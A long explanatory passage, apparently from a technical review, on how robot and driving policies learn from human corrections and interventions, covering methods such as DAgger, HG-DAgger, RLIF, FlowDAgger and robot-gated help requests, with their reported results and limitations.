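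With 50 correction episodes, the residual policy raised success from 40% to 100% on the books and from 20% to 70% on the belt, over 20 trials each. Averaged over three ways of collecting corrections, retraining from scratch lowered success by about 2 percentage points on the books and raised it by 5 on the belt. Fine-tuning lowered it by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. The retrained policy moved steadily but hardly picked up the corrections, while the fine-tuned policy moved erratically and soon reached unfamiliar states. Without force sensing, the residual policy was on course before the final push of the book in 70% of runs but completed the task in only 35%.

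One result goes against DAgger's practice of many rounds. The researchers also tried updating the residual policy after the first 20 episodes and then after every ten more, up to 50. The person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy always failed, whereas a single update on 50 episodes gave the 100% success rate. Xu and colleagues point to forgetting as a known risk of frequent updates on small batches. DAgger's guarantee assumes a good fit to all the data in every round, which such updates may not achieve. But this was one schedule on one task, so it doesn't show that repeated rounds are harmful in general.

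The headline figures probably overstate performance a little, because the researchers built the residual policy both with and without the base policy's action as an input and reported the better version for each task. With that input, the success rate was 100% on the book task and 25% on the belt task. Without it, the rates were 75% and 70%. A team that had to choose one version before testing might have got lower results. The researchers also advise starting only when the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

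### Steering a policy through its noise

FlowDAgger applies to policies that turn noise into an action over a series of small steps, often about ten. At each step the network computes a direction v from the current point x, the step number and the robot's observation. With K steps, the program then updates

x_{k+1} = x_k + v(x_k)/K.

The starting point x_0 is the noise and the end point x_K is the action. In a given situation the same noise always produces the same action, so choosing the noise determines the action. People correct a robot with movements and can't specify the right noise, so FlowDAgger runs the process backwards from the person's action to find the noise that would have produced it.

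Each backward step has to solve x_k = x_{k+1} − v(x_k)/K, in which the unknown x_k appears on both sides. The program starts with x_{k+1} as its guess for x_k, then updates the guess five times, each time by putting the current guess into the right-hand side. Suppose that v(x) = 2x and K = 10, so that each forward step multiplies x by 1.2. A step that ended at 1.2 started at 1. The guesses begin 1.2, 0.96, 1.008, 0.998, and the fifth update is within 0.0001 of the answer. Stopping after one update would leave an error of 4% at every step, and after ten steps the recovered noise would be about a third too small. Image generators can use a single update because they take far more steps, each far smaller.

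The accuracy also affects the robot's performance. On a simulated assembly task, the base policy succeeded 64% of the time. Training on noise from the one-update shortcut reduced this to 59%, while the more accurate method raised it to 87%.

A small network then learns to output the recovered noise in the situations the person corrected. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's own successful runs, paired with the noise that produced them, because a network trained only on the corrected situations would fit a handful of states and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

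The method can't teach the robot a movement that the base policy can't generate. For such a movement, the inversion finds only the nearest one the policy can generate, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the team may need to collect more data or change the weights.

### What an update does to other skills

Murray and colleagues also compared several update methods in simulation. Their base policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Each method used 50 additional runs per task. Ordinary fine-tuning used complete demonstrations, while the other methods used the robot's own runs with corrections where needed. In a separate test, the researchers adapted the model to hammering and then tried it on five tasks it had previously done almost perfectly.

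| Update | Average success on 12 tasks | Hammering | Five other tasks after the hammering update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 40% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 71% | 80% | 2% |
| LoRA on corrections | 68% | 68% | 30% |
| Residual policy on corrections | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger on corrections | 78% | 84% | 88% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to hammer nearly as well as FlowDAgger did, but the model lost almost all its other skills, which a re-test on hammering alone would not have shown. FlowDAgger also reduced success on a pushing task from 96% to 56%. It left the base policy's weights unchanged, but the network it added still altered the robot's behaviour while active. Engineers can switch that network off for other tasks, which restores the base policy's original behaviour.

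The table also shows that corrections are not always better than the same number of demonstrations. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations beat both LoRA and the residual policy trained on 50 corrected runs. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning changed all the weights and a demonstration needs the person for the whole run. On the real robots, FlowDAgger averaged 77%, compared with 65% for fine-tuning on demonstrations. It did better on six tasks, equally well on pushing a button and worse on stacking Jenga blocks.

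The residual policy clearly performed best in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but it performed worst among the correction methods here. Their setup had force readings and a purpose-built handle, and their tasks depended on contact. Neither experiment shows which update is best for a new task.

### Why corrections can be poor

All of these updates copy what the person did, including the person's errors. People label badly when their commands have no effect on the machine, as the drone pilot did. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes labelling a learner's states afterwards as unnatural in tasks where timing matters, such as driving.

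Taking control gives the person feedback, but the handover adds an unintended jolt to the recording. If the robot is pressing a book against the shelf, for example, the person rarely applies the same force at once. With a joystick or a similar device, the person also needs a moment to match their hand movements to the robot's. When Xu and colleagues trained their force-sensing residual policy on 50 episodes with takeovers, success was 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 lower on the belt than with 50 episodes of nudges. The robot trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling its fingers away too early.

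People also intervene late. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of keeping its distance. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence add in *π*0.6* that even expert operators intervene with uneven quality and cannot improve subtle aspects of the behaviour such as its speed.

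Another problem is that after a takeover, people usually finish the task from wherever the robot has ended up, so each correction shows a difficult manoeuvre from a different unfamiliar position. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask the operator to move the robot back to a familiar position first, then complete the current part of the task and end the run. Moving back is easier to learn because the robot can return to any of many positions. For example, a shirt can be almost anywhere near a hanger before the robot tries to hang it, but the collar has to go over the hanger precisely.

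A robot that can back out of a failed attempt can try again. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and attempts are independent, three attempts include at least one success 97% of the time. Ordinary demonstrations teach little of this recovery behaviour, which Hu and colleagues found in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large robot dataset. On three real two-armed tasks, their method achieved higher success for the amount of data collected than either full demonstrations or ordinary takeovers. They also report beating the best earlier system with a tenth of the data and collection time. Retrying works only if the failure is reversible, so it doesn't help after the robot has dropped and broken a glass.

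### Learning from the intervention without copying it

Luo and colleagues argue that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can fix it. Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), therefore learns from the fact that a person intervened, without assuming that the correction was good. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to interventions, including choices made several steps earlier. The person's actions still enter the dataset, but the policy can learn better ones.

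The RLIF experiments used simulated experts of varying skill, on a scale where 100 is the score of a good reference expert. On a task of rotating a pen in a robot hand, with an expert at about 90, RLIF scored 88 and the best version of DAgger 79. With an expert at about 10, they scored 64 and 29. Plain behavioural cloning scored 54, which suggests that copying the poor expert's corrections did more harm than good. On a walking task with an expert at about 20, RLIF scored 103 and the best version of DAgger 20. When the walking expert was excellent, one version of DAgger slightly outscored RLIF, 113 to 109.

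These results depend on experts who can judge actions well even though they perform the task badly. The simulated expert used a separate estimate of how good each action was, and usually intervened when its own action looked better than the learner's by more than a margin δ. When interventions came at random times instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35. RLIF also did worse as the expert's estimates became less accurate.

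The theory has the same structure. Under the researchers' model of when experts intervene, the learner's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

min(shortfall of the judge, shortfall of the expert) + δε/(1 − γ).

The judge is the policy behind the expert's estimates, and ε is the larger of the rates at which the learner's choices differ from the judge's and from the expert's. γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. DAgger's bound contains only the expert's shortfall, so RLIF's bound is better when the judge is better than the expert. RLIF thus assumes that people know when something is wrong, instead of assuming that they know what to do. Its reward does not discourage hazards that the supervisor fails to notice.

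A person also supervised a real robot arm with this method. The arm learnt to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It learnt to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of learning with a residual policy. The reward is based on task success, which a person judges because a camera may not show whether a plug is fully in its socket. The person can also nudge the robot or stop a dangerous run. A scale factor limits how much the residual policy can change the frozen base policy's actions. The paper reports an average success rate above 95% after 1.5 hours of training on real robots.

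### Corrections at the scale of a generalist model

Amin and colleagues used corrections to improve a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model made espresso, folded laundry and, in a factory, assembled cardboard boxes. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task. They then let it work, recorded whether each run succeeded, and had operators step in during some runs.

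RECAP trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Comparing its predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the action has an advantage of +20. If the second prediction were 370, the advantage would be −20. During training, each action comes with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. When the robot works, the program supplies the positive label to elicit the model's better behaviour.

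This lets the model learn from its own good and bad runs as well as from people. Human corrections always get the positive label because the researchers assume that experts correct well, so the model copies any late or clumsy corrections too. After each round, they restart training from the original pretrained model with all the data for the task. They found this useful for preventing drift.

The researchers collected 450 unaided runs and 287 runs with corrections for varied laundry, 414 and 429 for espresso, and 600 and 360 in each of two rounds for boxes. On varied laundry and espresso, the failure rate roughly halved compared with the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the number of successful runs per hour more than doubled. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The researchers also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break.

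It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the corrections, because the new data also included hundreds of unaided runs. Amin and colleagues did not test the model with an equal amount of new demonstrations. On a simpler laundry task with T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and success still rose above 90% after one round of 300 runs. By then the robot worked at nearly the operators' speed, which made it hard for them to correct it.

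They also tried to remove one specific fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid out the shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often failed, so nearly every run was useful for training. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any interventions, but the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided runs and 658 with corrections for the same experiment.

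The halved failure rate also counts harmless and dangerous failures together. Most failures in the box task were timeouts, which counted the same as a crushed box. An espresso run failed if the robot spilt the coffee or took longer than 200 seconds.

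## What do the expert's interventions reveal about unsafe behaviour?

A record of interventions can show the difference between failures that a success rate counts the same, such as a timeout and a crushed box. Each intervention marks a moment when someone who knew the task was unwilling to let the machine continue. The recording shows where the machine was, what it had just done and what the person did instead.

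### Reading an intervention log

The log below is invented. A lane-keeping car drives 100 kilometres, the engineers retrain it on the driver's corrections, and it drives another 100.

| Entry | Round | Setting | Just before the takeover | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left bend | Car runs wide | Steers left |
| 2 | 1 | Roadworks | Car follows the old lane markings | Steers right |
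| 3 | 1 | Left bend | Car runs wide | Steers left |
| 4 | 1 | Left bend, wet road | Car runs wide | Steers left and brakes |
| 5 | 1 | Junction, low sun | Car does not slow for a cyclist | Brakes hard |
| 6 | 2 | Roadworks | Car follows the old lane markings | Steers right |
| 7 | 2 | Left bend | Car runs wide | Steers left |
| 8 | 2 | Roadworks | Car follows the old lane markings | Steers right |

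The eight entries can be grouped by setting and by what the car was doing into three failure modes, which are recurring kinds of failure with a common cause or setting. The car runs wide on left bends, follows old markings at roadworks, and fails to slow for a cyclist. The grouping takes some judgement, since entry 4 might belong to a separate problem with wet roads and one entry isn't enough to tell.

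Interventions fell from five to three, but this may be because the second route had fewer difficult situations. Suppose the first route had 60 left bends and the second had 20. The driver then intervened on 5% of left bends in both rounds, so the log contains no evidence that retraining helped there. Interventions at roadworks rose from one to two. The cyclist problem disappeared from the log, but perhaps no cyclist crossed in low sun during the second round. Engineers therefore need to record how often each situation came up, as well as how often the driver intervened in it.

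Sorting thousands of entries by hand is impractical. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated this for recorded failures. They used a model that handles images and text to infer why each failure happened, then grouped similar explanations. The groups helped them choose what data to collect next and improve a system that detects failures during operation.

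A falling rate of interventions may also reflect a change in the supervisor. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that as a policy improves, people may trust it to recover from minor mistakes and so wait longer before intervening. If so, intervention logs from early and late rounds are not comparable.

### HG-DAgger and the measurement of doubt

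*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, was an early attempt to derive a measure of risk from interventions. It adds only the expert's actions during takeovers to the dataset, and it logs how uncertain the learner was at each takeover.

HG-DAgger measures the learner's uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task. Each network outputs a steering angle and a speed. These outputs tend to be similar in familiar states and to differ where the training data are sparse. The program calculates the variance of each output across the ensemble, and the learner's "doubt" is the square root of the sum of the squared variances. For example, variances of 0.03 and 0.04 give a doubt of 0.05. Kelly and colleagues expected high doubt to go with danger, partly because the learner has had little training in states where doubt is high,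 and partly because experts tend to avoid dangerous places, which leaves few examples of them.

An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, let the learner act only while its doubt was below a threshold, but included no way to choose the threshold. HG-DAgger sets it to the average doubt over the last quarter of the logged interventions, which come from the policies most like the final one. If there were 12 interventions and the last three had doubts of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, the threshold would be 0.06. Two of those three takeovers happened at lower doubts, so two states that the person considered unsafe would be classed as safe. Any threshold set by averaging will misclassify some of the averaged interventions in this way unless their doubts are all equal.

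Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart in random lanes, so the learner had to weave between them. It received measurements such as its speed and distance from the obstacles, rather than camera images. Each policy first learned by cloning the expert on 10,000 labels, then went through five rounds of training that each added about 2,000 more. The last round of HG-DAgger added fewer because the learner seldom needed help by then.

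To test the threshold in simulation, the researchers started the trained policy in states with doubt below or above it and let the policy drive. They drew both groups from the same range of fairly ordinary positions, speeds and angles, so that the high-doubt group didn't consist of states that were impossible to recover from.

| Starting state | Collisions per metre | Road departures per metre | Average length of a departure |
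|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safe | 0.000607 | 0.000607 | 1.63 seconds |
| Judged unsafe | 0.007533 | 0.012092 | 3.74 seconds |

States judged unsafe led to about 12 times as many collisions per metre and 20 times as many road departures as states judged safe. The threshold therefore separated more dangerous states from less dangerous ones. But the states judged safe still led to a collision about every 1,650 metres, which would be disastrous for a real car.

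The researchers also trained and tested policies on a real vehicle. The road and the obstacles were virtual, and a safety driver watched the real surroundings. These are the results for the first 5,000 samples, on five obstacle layouts.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
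| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

In the last column, a lower figure means that the distribution of steering angles is closer to the human driver's. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove about a kilometre. Over that distance, a difference of one collision is weak evidence that the methods differ, and we can infer almost nothing about rare collisions from seeing none.

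For the policy trained on the vehicle, maps of the surrounding road also marked each point as safe or risky according to the learner's doubt. With the learned threshold, the risky area roughly matched the parked cars and the land beyond the road. Tripling the threshold made the map show dangerous areas as safe, while cutting it to a third made much of the open road appear risky. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure examined. However, the measures only compared the map with free and occupied space, so a free spot just in front of a parked car counts as safe even if a car travelling through it can no longer stop in time.

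Later results for doubt are more mixed. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) compares doubt with a separately learned predictor of failure, using an ensemble of ten policies and 200 test runs. Each measure worked best in some cases. Raising an alarm when either measure indicated trouble gave at least reasonable results overall.

A bigger concern is that a policy's doubt may not track its errors far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines ensembles that predict what will happen next, rather than choose actions. In situations like those the task policy produces, disagreement within the ensemble ranked the prediction errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678, but under random behaviour the correlation was 0.027, which is no evidence of a relationship. If the same is true of driving policies, their doubt is less informative in unfamiliar situations,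 where a warning would be most useful.

### What silence can mean

HG-DAgger does not use the stretches in which nobody intervenes, though a driver who lets the car continue for ten minutes has given some information about its driving. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses this information in a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL assumes that the expert tolerates any action within a "good enough" region and takes over as soon as the learner leaves it.

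EIL divides each run into three parts. In the driving experiments, the learner's last 15 steps before the expert took over, or about three metres of driving, counted as bad. Everything before that counted as good enough, and the expert's actions were examples to copy. The learner then learns a cost for each action in each state. Training aims to keep the cost of good-enough actions below a fixed limit and that of bad ones above it, and to give the expert's action a lower cost than the alternatives.

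Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained only on recoveries can copy them almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them. They tested this with a person supervising a one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of expert control to learn to avoid collisions, and EIL needed 311. Behavioural cloning still crashed after 1,680. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, because most of its training examples were abrupt recoveries. Its steering had a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person. The HG-DAgger car did keep slightly further from obstacles than the EIL car, averaging 44 centimetres compared with 40.

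Treating a lack of intervention as approval can produce a very unsafe policy if the expert reacts slowly. Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car on a busy motorway, then trained policies on the data in several ways. The EIL policy crashed or left the road in every test run, and the HG-DAgger policy did so in 85% of runs. The experts had often reacted late, so many unsafe actions fell outside the period that EIL treats as suspect and entered the training data as good examples. At a simulated roundabout, however, EIL did better than HG-DAgger, failing in 30% of runs compared with 36%.

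Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed rule with a model of the person's decision. The person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the benefit is worth the effort. In simplified form, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. If taking over would be worth 3 units and the effort is 1, the probability of an intervention is Φ(3 − 1), or about 98%. If the jar is plastic and taking over is worth only 0.5, the probability falls to 31%. If the jar is glass but the person wrongly expects the robot to stop as well as they would stop it, they see no benefit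 in taking over and the probability is 16%.

The last case matters most for safety. The robot's behaviour is as dangerous as in the first case, yet the person probably won't intervene because they have misjudged the robot. MILE trains a second network to represent the person's expectations, but assumes those expectations are accurate.

The model is still useful for training. With it, a real robot learning to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs each, while the other imitation methods hardly improved. In a study with ten participants, the model also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. An acknowledged limitation is that it uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot fails in a way they can still correct.

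### When people actually step in

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied this timing directly. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learnt three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers used a well-trained reference policy to estimate how good each action was and how close each state was to success.

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made little progress over the preceding steps. The participants were reacting to this lack of progress, and seldom to a single bad action. This may be partly due to the study's design, because the participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. People told to prevent damage might behave differently.

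This means that the mistake may appear in the log well before the takeover, and that slow, fumbling behaviour may be overrepresented among the takeovers. A robot that moves quickly towards its goal but passes too close to someone's hand may not prompt a takeover, because it is still making progress.

It's hard to predict when a person will intervene. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments of intervention, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions. For a rule based on the quality of single actions, the figures were 45% and 11%. The corrections were also unreliable. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Some of the other corrections may have been part of a different approach that would have worked equally well, such as grasping from the other side. An intervention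 is therefore better evidence that the person was dissatisfied than that the robot's latest action was wrong.

Many interventions also come late. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that participants often waited until the end of the task to intervene. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, some experts failed to react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

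The researchers measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert, which let them control the timing. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large datasets with low, average and high delay. As delay increased, the average score fell from 4,165 to 3,714, then 3,343. Early terminations roughly tripled from low to high delay.

Their remedy is to ask the experts afterwards how late they were, on a scale of four:

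1. The learner made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps, slowed down badly or missed a clear chance to finish.
3. It needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert could not save it.

The program assumes that a stretch of driving that made even a tolerant expert take over was probably worse than one that a stricter expert let pass. From many such comparisons, it learns a cost for each action, including actions that led to no takeover. On the motorway, this reduced the share of runs ending in failure to 34%, compared with 58% for cruder labels that recorded only how tolerant the expert was meant to be.

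The scale would also make the record better evidence about safety. In the invented log, grading a bend 1 and the cyclist 3 would distinguish untidy driving from a near miss, which a count of interventions does not do.

### Showing the person what comes next

People could intervene earlier if they knew what the learner was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw the car's expected path on the supervisor's screen. The program calculates this path as if the learner repeated its current action for ten steps, or one second. If the path ends in a collision, the supervisor can take over before the car gets there.

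But when the supervisor takes over early, while the car is still safe, the learner gets no examples from the dangerous states further along the path. The researchers fill this new gap in the data with predicted states. They assume that the supervisor's current action would be better than the learner's in each of the next four predicted states, and they train the learner to prefer it there. Predicting further ahead covers more dangerous states, but the supervisor's current action is less likely to suit them. In the driving task, four steps worked best.

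After 10,000 steps of simulated driving with a human supervisor, the policy completed 76% of test routes. The best of the other methods completed 46%, and EIL completed 1%. The human driver completed 95%. The supervisor controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 32% to 69% for the other interactive methods. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assume the expert always knows the right action.

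*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real robot arms. The operator wears a headset that shows the next 1.5 seconds of planned gripper movement in the actual workspace. During a takeover, the policy keeps producing plans, and the operator releases control when a plan looks acceptable. The program pairs each rejected plan with the movement the robot made instead, then trains the policy to favour that movement.

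They compared this with HG-DAgger, where the expert made corrections without the preview, on tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learnt from five runs with corrections. Averaged over tasks and amounts of earlier training, the success rate of a diffusion policy was 70.3% with the preview and 44.0% without it. For a larger pretrained model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

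The consistent gain came from combining early corrections with rejected plans, so the preview alone does not explain it. When the researchers trained policies by plain cloning on the early corrections, success rose on two tasks, stayed the same on one and fell from 48% to 40% on another. The simulated driving experiments also support this explanation. With a program as the expert, cloning the early corrections gave 42% success, and adding the preferences raised it to 81%.

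The results may also be fragile. When Jiang and colleagues mixed two runs of early corrections with three runs of ordinary ones, their method did worse on all four tasks than it did with either kind alone, and never succeeded more than 20% of the time. With five runs of corrections and 25 tests per condition, some of the differences on single tasks may be due to chance.

Early interventions give engineers a record of what the robot was planning, including plans the operator stopped it from carrying out. But the engineers see even fewer actual failures, so they depend more on the operator's judgement that a plan was dangerous.

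### What the record misses

The expert must notice the behaviour, recognise it as a problem and intervene in time, so the log does not include all unsafe behaviour.

The supervisor may be unable to see the hazard. Participants in the Q-OIL study watched two camera views, so they could not have reacted to anything outside them. A preview can also hide hazards. One version of the driving forecast treats all other traffic as stationary, so the path may look clear when another car is about to cross it. Closer attention from the supervisor would not help here, but more cameras or a separate distance sensor would.

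Slow harms are also easy to miss. A robot that grips each part slightly too hard may complete every run while weakening thousands of parts. The supervisor has no reason to intervene, so EIL would count all those grips as good enough. Zhu and colleagues model an expert who considers only a limited window of recent steps, and leave out errors that build up over longer periods. Engineers have to inspect the parts or the force readings afterwards to find such harms.

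If the expert makes the same mistake as the learner, the intervention log will not show it. A driver who habitually passes cyclists too closely will not intervene when the car does the same, and probably taught it to do so. A written rule can catch this. For example, a program can flag every recorded pass closer than 1.5 metres, whoever was driving.

Attention also lapses, particularly when interventions are rarely needed. In a one-second lapse, a car travels about 5 metres at the speed in the HG-DAgger simulation and about 30 metres at motorway speed. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires an alert supervisor, and they leave it to later work to study how burdensome this is.

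A takeover cuts the learner's run short, so no one sees what would have happened without it. The log may therefore contain many false alarms, and the engineers can't tell which entries matter most.

One remedy is to reconstruct the moment of takeover in a simulator and let the policy continue. If the policy hits a cyclist in 70 of 100 replays of one takeover but leaves the road in only 2 of 100 replays of another on a bend, the engineers know which problem to fix first. Kelly and colleagues did something similar when they started their policy in states judged unsafe and counted the collisions. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Cai and colleagues note that simulated driving often differs from real driving because the vehicle model is imperfect and other road users are unpredictable.

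In a simulator, engineers can also let the model drive some runs without a supervisor. Zhu and colleagues added unsupervised runs to their training data and automatically gave the worst grade to every run that ended in failure. With these runs in the training data, 34% of motorway test drives ended in failure, compared with 50% without them.

A second person can check for lapses of attention by reviewing the recordings without seeing the supervisor's interventions. The overlap between the hazards each person found gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the supervisor caught 20 hazards and the reviewer 15, of which 12 were the same. The reviewer found 12 of the supervisor's 20, or 60%. If the reviewer also found 60% of all hazards, there were 25 in total. Together they found 23, which leaves about two that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the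 same way. The calculation assumes that the two people miss things independently, so the estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for anyone to spot. It also leaves out hazards that don't appear in the recordings.

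## Can the learner tell when it is about to fail?

When a person decides when to intervene, they must watch every run, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. This is tiring even with one robot, and nobody can do it for fifty. In robot-gated methods, the system signals when it needs help, so one person can supervise several robots and attend to each only when it signals.

To predict failure, the learner computes a score at each step and requests help when the score crosses a threshold. Methods differ mainly in what the score measures. Each can fail to request help before a failure, or request it during a run that would have gone well without it.

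### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs and would fail in 10 of them. A hypothetical detector gives each run a risk score, and the engineers can choose one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests | Share of requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 198 | 4% |

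Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches three more failures but adds 40 needless requests, or about 13 per failure. Lowering it from medium to low catches one more failure and adds another 148 needless requests. That many requests are justified if the failure would crush someone's hand, but far too many if the robot would only drop a sponge.

Most requests are needless even at the medium threshold, because successful runs outnumber failures 99 to 1. The share of needless requests grows as the policy improves. If retraining cuts the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 and the detector stays equally accurate, the medium threshold produces more than 600 needless requests for every failure it catches. A person who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the next request even if it is correct.

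### Predicting departure from the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested it in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program with access to the exact positions of other cars. When the second network predicted a larger difference, the expert took over, and only those states were added to the dataset. After the initial cloning, the learner's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05 on about 22% of the training examples.

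With this arrangement, even the cloned policy drove the test tracks perfectly. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the learner drove perfectly without the expert. It also improved much faster than a DAgger learner trained on the same number of labels, probably because SafeDAgger used its labels on difficult states.

But how dangerous a departure from the expert is depends on the situation. A steering difference of 0.06 is harmless on a wide empty road, while 0.04 may be too much beside a wall. The prediction also covered only steering, so a car that drove straight towards a stationary lorry without braking would have counted as safe.

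### Disagreement, novelty and risk

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore added a second condition. The learner may act only if its action is close to the expert's and its doubt, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, is low. Comparing actions requires the expert to be present, so only the doubt condition can be used to call an absent expert. Like HG-DAgger, the method assumes that high doubt indicates danger.

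In a test on a simulated pendulum, both conditions let the learner act in the same share of states. The condition that compared the learner with the expert let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where the two happened to agree. The doubt condition kept it close to states the expert had labelled. On a simulated running task, the doubt condition also trained better learners when the joint performance of learner and expert fell by the same amount under both conditions.

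A learner that relies on doubt alone to predict failure typically errs by treating familiar states as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that doubt alone permits arbitrarily large mistakes in familiar states, and that some tasks keep the expert close to danger all the time. For example, if a robot reaches past a hot pan in every demonstration, that state is familiar but still dangerous.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) also measures novelty with an ensemble, and adds a network that estimates the chance of completing the task. It requests help when a state is novel or the chance of success is low, so it can flag familiar but risky states. The engineers decide beforehand how often they are willing to help. If they choose 5% of the time, for instance, they could set a threshold at the score that only 5% of states exceed.

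Training the risk estimate requires failures, which a team may not be able to allow on real machines. The budget also does not depend on how much help the learner needs, so a poor learner may need more than the 5% it is allowed, while a good one uses up its allowance on needless requests.

### Requests that adapt to the learner

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also bases requests for help on the learner's departure from the expert, but aims to anticipate it. The method, AIM, trains a network to output +1 for the learner's action wherever it differs clearly from the expert's, and −1 for the expert's own action. Training also passes high values back to earlier steps, so the network's output can rise before a mistake happens. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions are labelled +1 and it requests help less often.

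In simulated driving, with 2,000 steps of expert control for each method, the AIM learner completed 82% of test runs, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without passing values back, AIM completed 57%, so foresight seems to account for most of its lead. In a grid world where the learner has to find its way through doors, AIM reached 63%, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 38% for EnsembleDAgger.

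The experts in both tests were trained networks. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert behaves correctly, and they did not study human experts, who might answer requests slowly or inconsistently.

### Learning from the learner's own runs

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Its output should be at least 0.5 for behaviour like the expert's and lower for anything else. When the output stays below 0.5 for a set number of steps in a row, the robot stops and the supervisor says whether the robot was about to fail.

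That number starts at 20 steps, or two seconds. Each false alarm raises it by one, and each failure the supervisor has to catch without a warning lowers it by three, so the system adjusts to the supervisor's tolerance for error. A missed failure changes the number only if the supervisor notices it, so someone still has to watch while the system adjusts.

Waiting for a long sequence of low scores makes the warning late. On three simulated tasks of pushing and placing objects, the sequence had to last 30 to 50 steps before the predictions were right more often than not. That took three to five seconds, in runs of only seven or eight seconds. More training data did not consistently improve the predictions. The learner can also stop to ask for help only when standing still is safe, which rules out a car on a motorway.

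### Watching progress instead of the policy

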